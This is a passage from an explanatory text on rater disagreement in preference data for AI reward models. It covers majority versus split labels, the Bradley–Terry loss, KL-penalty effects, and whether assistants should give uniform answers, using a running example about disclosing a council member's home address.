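Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, ran such a test with crowd workers, who rated how closely 50 pairs of words were related and how toxic 50 Wikipedia comments were. Other workers discussed their disagreements in groups of two or three and had to propose a guideline before leaving. The researchers added five or six of these guidelines to each task's instructions and gave the revised instructions to new raters. Disagreement fell by 22.2% on the most disputed tenth of the word pairs and by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth of the comments. Across all the items, average disagreement rose slightly, but the change was not significant.

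A tenth of 50 items is only five per task. Items with unusually high disagreement also tend to show less disagreement when rated again, even if nothing is done in between. Another group of new raters provides a partial check on this. They got extra context instead of guidelines, and their disagreement on the same items did not fall significantly. The result is modest evidence for discussing the cases with the most disagreement, and a reason not to discuss every case.

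Raters gave a range instead of a single score, which let the researchers separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. When raters could see the comment being replied to, their uncertainty about the most ambiguous comments fell by 25.7%. If raters can't tell whether the council member's address is public, they need the search results. Discussion is more useful when they know the facts and still disagree about how much a protest outside a home matters.

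### Labels for cases that stay disputed

Some cases will still divide raters after the test is revised, and how to label them depends on why the raters disagree. The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, first reviewed their own labels alongside the others' answers and corrected their mistakes. They then sorted the remaining disagreements into kinds, including errors and differences of perspective. Seeing other people's answers may encourage raters to conform, so developers who use this method should also keep the original labels.

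In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), raters reviewed the majority label for each sample, flagged the labels they disputed and discussed them as a group. They used "cannot say" when they agreed that nobody could tell from the sample, and "no consensus" when they could not agree. This distinction is worth copying because the first kind of case needs more information and the second needs a decision.

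Suppose 60% of raters prefer B to C and no mistake or missing fact explains the split. The developer can drop the pair, send it to an expert, use the majority label or keep the split as a probability.

Dropping the pair avoids false certainty, but users will still ask for addresses, and the assistant will have to generalize from easier cases. Dropping it also makes the raters appear to agree more than they do. An expert is a good choice when expertise can settle the matter, such as whether a privacy law covers landlords. If the question is purely one of balancing, the expert is making policy, especially when B and C are on a par. The decision should then go into the rules or the precedent file, with a reason, so that it also applies to the next case.

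The choice between the majority label and the split changes what the reward model learns. The usual training objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is based on the Bradley–Terry model. Let d be the score of B minus the score of C, and let p be the share of raters who prefer B. The average loss, which training tries to minimize, is

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

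Here σ(d) is the model's predicted chance that a rater prefers B. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the actual share. If p is 0.6, that happens at

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A majority label replaces the target of 0.6 with 1. The slope is then σ(d) − 1, which is negative for any gap d, so widening the gap always reduces the loss. The loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, about 0.007 at a gap of 5 and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and the model has to fit other pairs, but a 60–40 pair still pushes the scores apart exactly as a unanimous pair does. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that majority labels make models overconfident on the cases that deserve the least confidence. The paper tested this on one hate speech dataset and presents the extension to reward models as a hypothesis.

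But keeping the split requires several labels for each pair, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) had to restrict its experiments to datasets with several annotators per comparison. Even with five raters, the estimate is rough. If they split 3–2, the true share who favor the majority's choice could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried using the level of agreement directly as a training target and notes that such labels are difficult to use effectively.

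The split may also disappear later in training. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If that model gives B and C equally often, the odds of B to C at the theoretical optimum after training are (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β). With β at 1, the assistant gives B 60% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it gives B about 98% of the time. A small gap therefore doesn't ensure that users see both responses in proportion. Its main effect is that other factors can more easily outweigh the preference for B, whether they are good reasons in a particular case or bad ones, such as a bias towards longer answers.

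Keeping every individual label on record is reasonable whichever option the developer chooses. A single label is appropriate once the developer has made and published a decision, because raters are then applying a rule. Until then, the split describes what raters think more accurately than a single label would.

### Whether everyone should get the same answer

Some critics think it is a mistake to pursue uniform labels at all. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn of ambiguity collapse, which happens when a word such as "harmful" has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally work it out. Institutions also settle the meaning of ambiguous words, but usually with traceable reasons, an identifiable author and some way to appeal. A model settles it for enormous numbers of people, who often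 treat its output as final.

This objection applies to the 60–40 case. If the assistant always gives B, users will never learn that two raters in five thought a protest outside a home was worth the risk. Other developers may train on the same labels, and an arbitrary choice could gradually become the standard meaning of "privacy". This also moves the power to decide from courts and legislatures to a company.

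Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, make a related argument about courts. They think mechanical consistency is welcome in tasks with clear rules, such as reviewing contracts, but reduces acceptance where judges must weigh values and attend to the particular case. Their evidence comes from surveys in which different groups answered different questions, so it can't show that people dislike the consistency itself. Respondents may instead expect an AI judge to be wrong or biased. Still, high agreement among raters is no evidence that users will accept the result.

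The main reply is that the people affected need to know what to expect. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement, and He and colleagues suggest a similar standard for AI rules. An organizer can plan around a rule they dislike, for instance by holding the protest at the council offices, but not around an assistant that gives one member of the group the address and refuses the next.

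If the assistant gave out the council member's address in 40% of attempts, independently each time, someone who asked five times would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting it. An assistant that reproduced the raters' split would therefore barely protect the address from a persistent user, even though most raters wanted to protect it.

A developer can make an assistant behave uniformly and still disclose the disagreement by publishing the rule, the share of raters who opposed it and the reason for the decision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. When a user asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a child, an assistant can set out several views and leave the choice to the parent, but when a user asks for an address, it must either give or withhold it.

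Predictability is a good reason to have one rule, but it doesn't show that the developer should be the one to choose it. An outside appeal body would help, as it does in content moderation, if the developer updates the rules and the precedent file to reflect its decisions. The developer could also give the disputed cases to new raters every year or so, and reconsider a rule if the split among raters has clearly changed.
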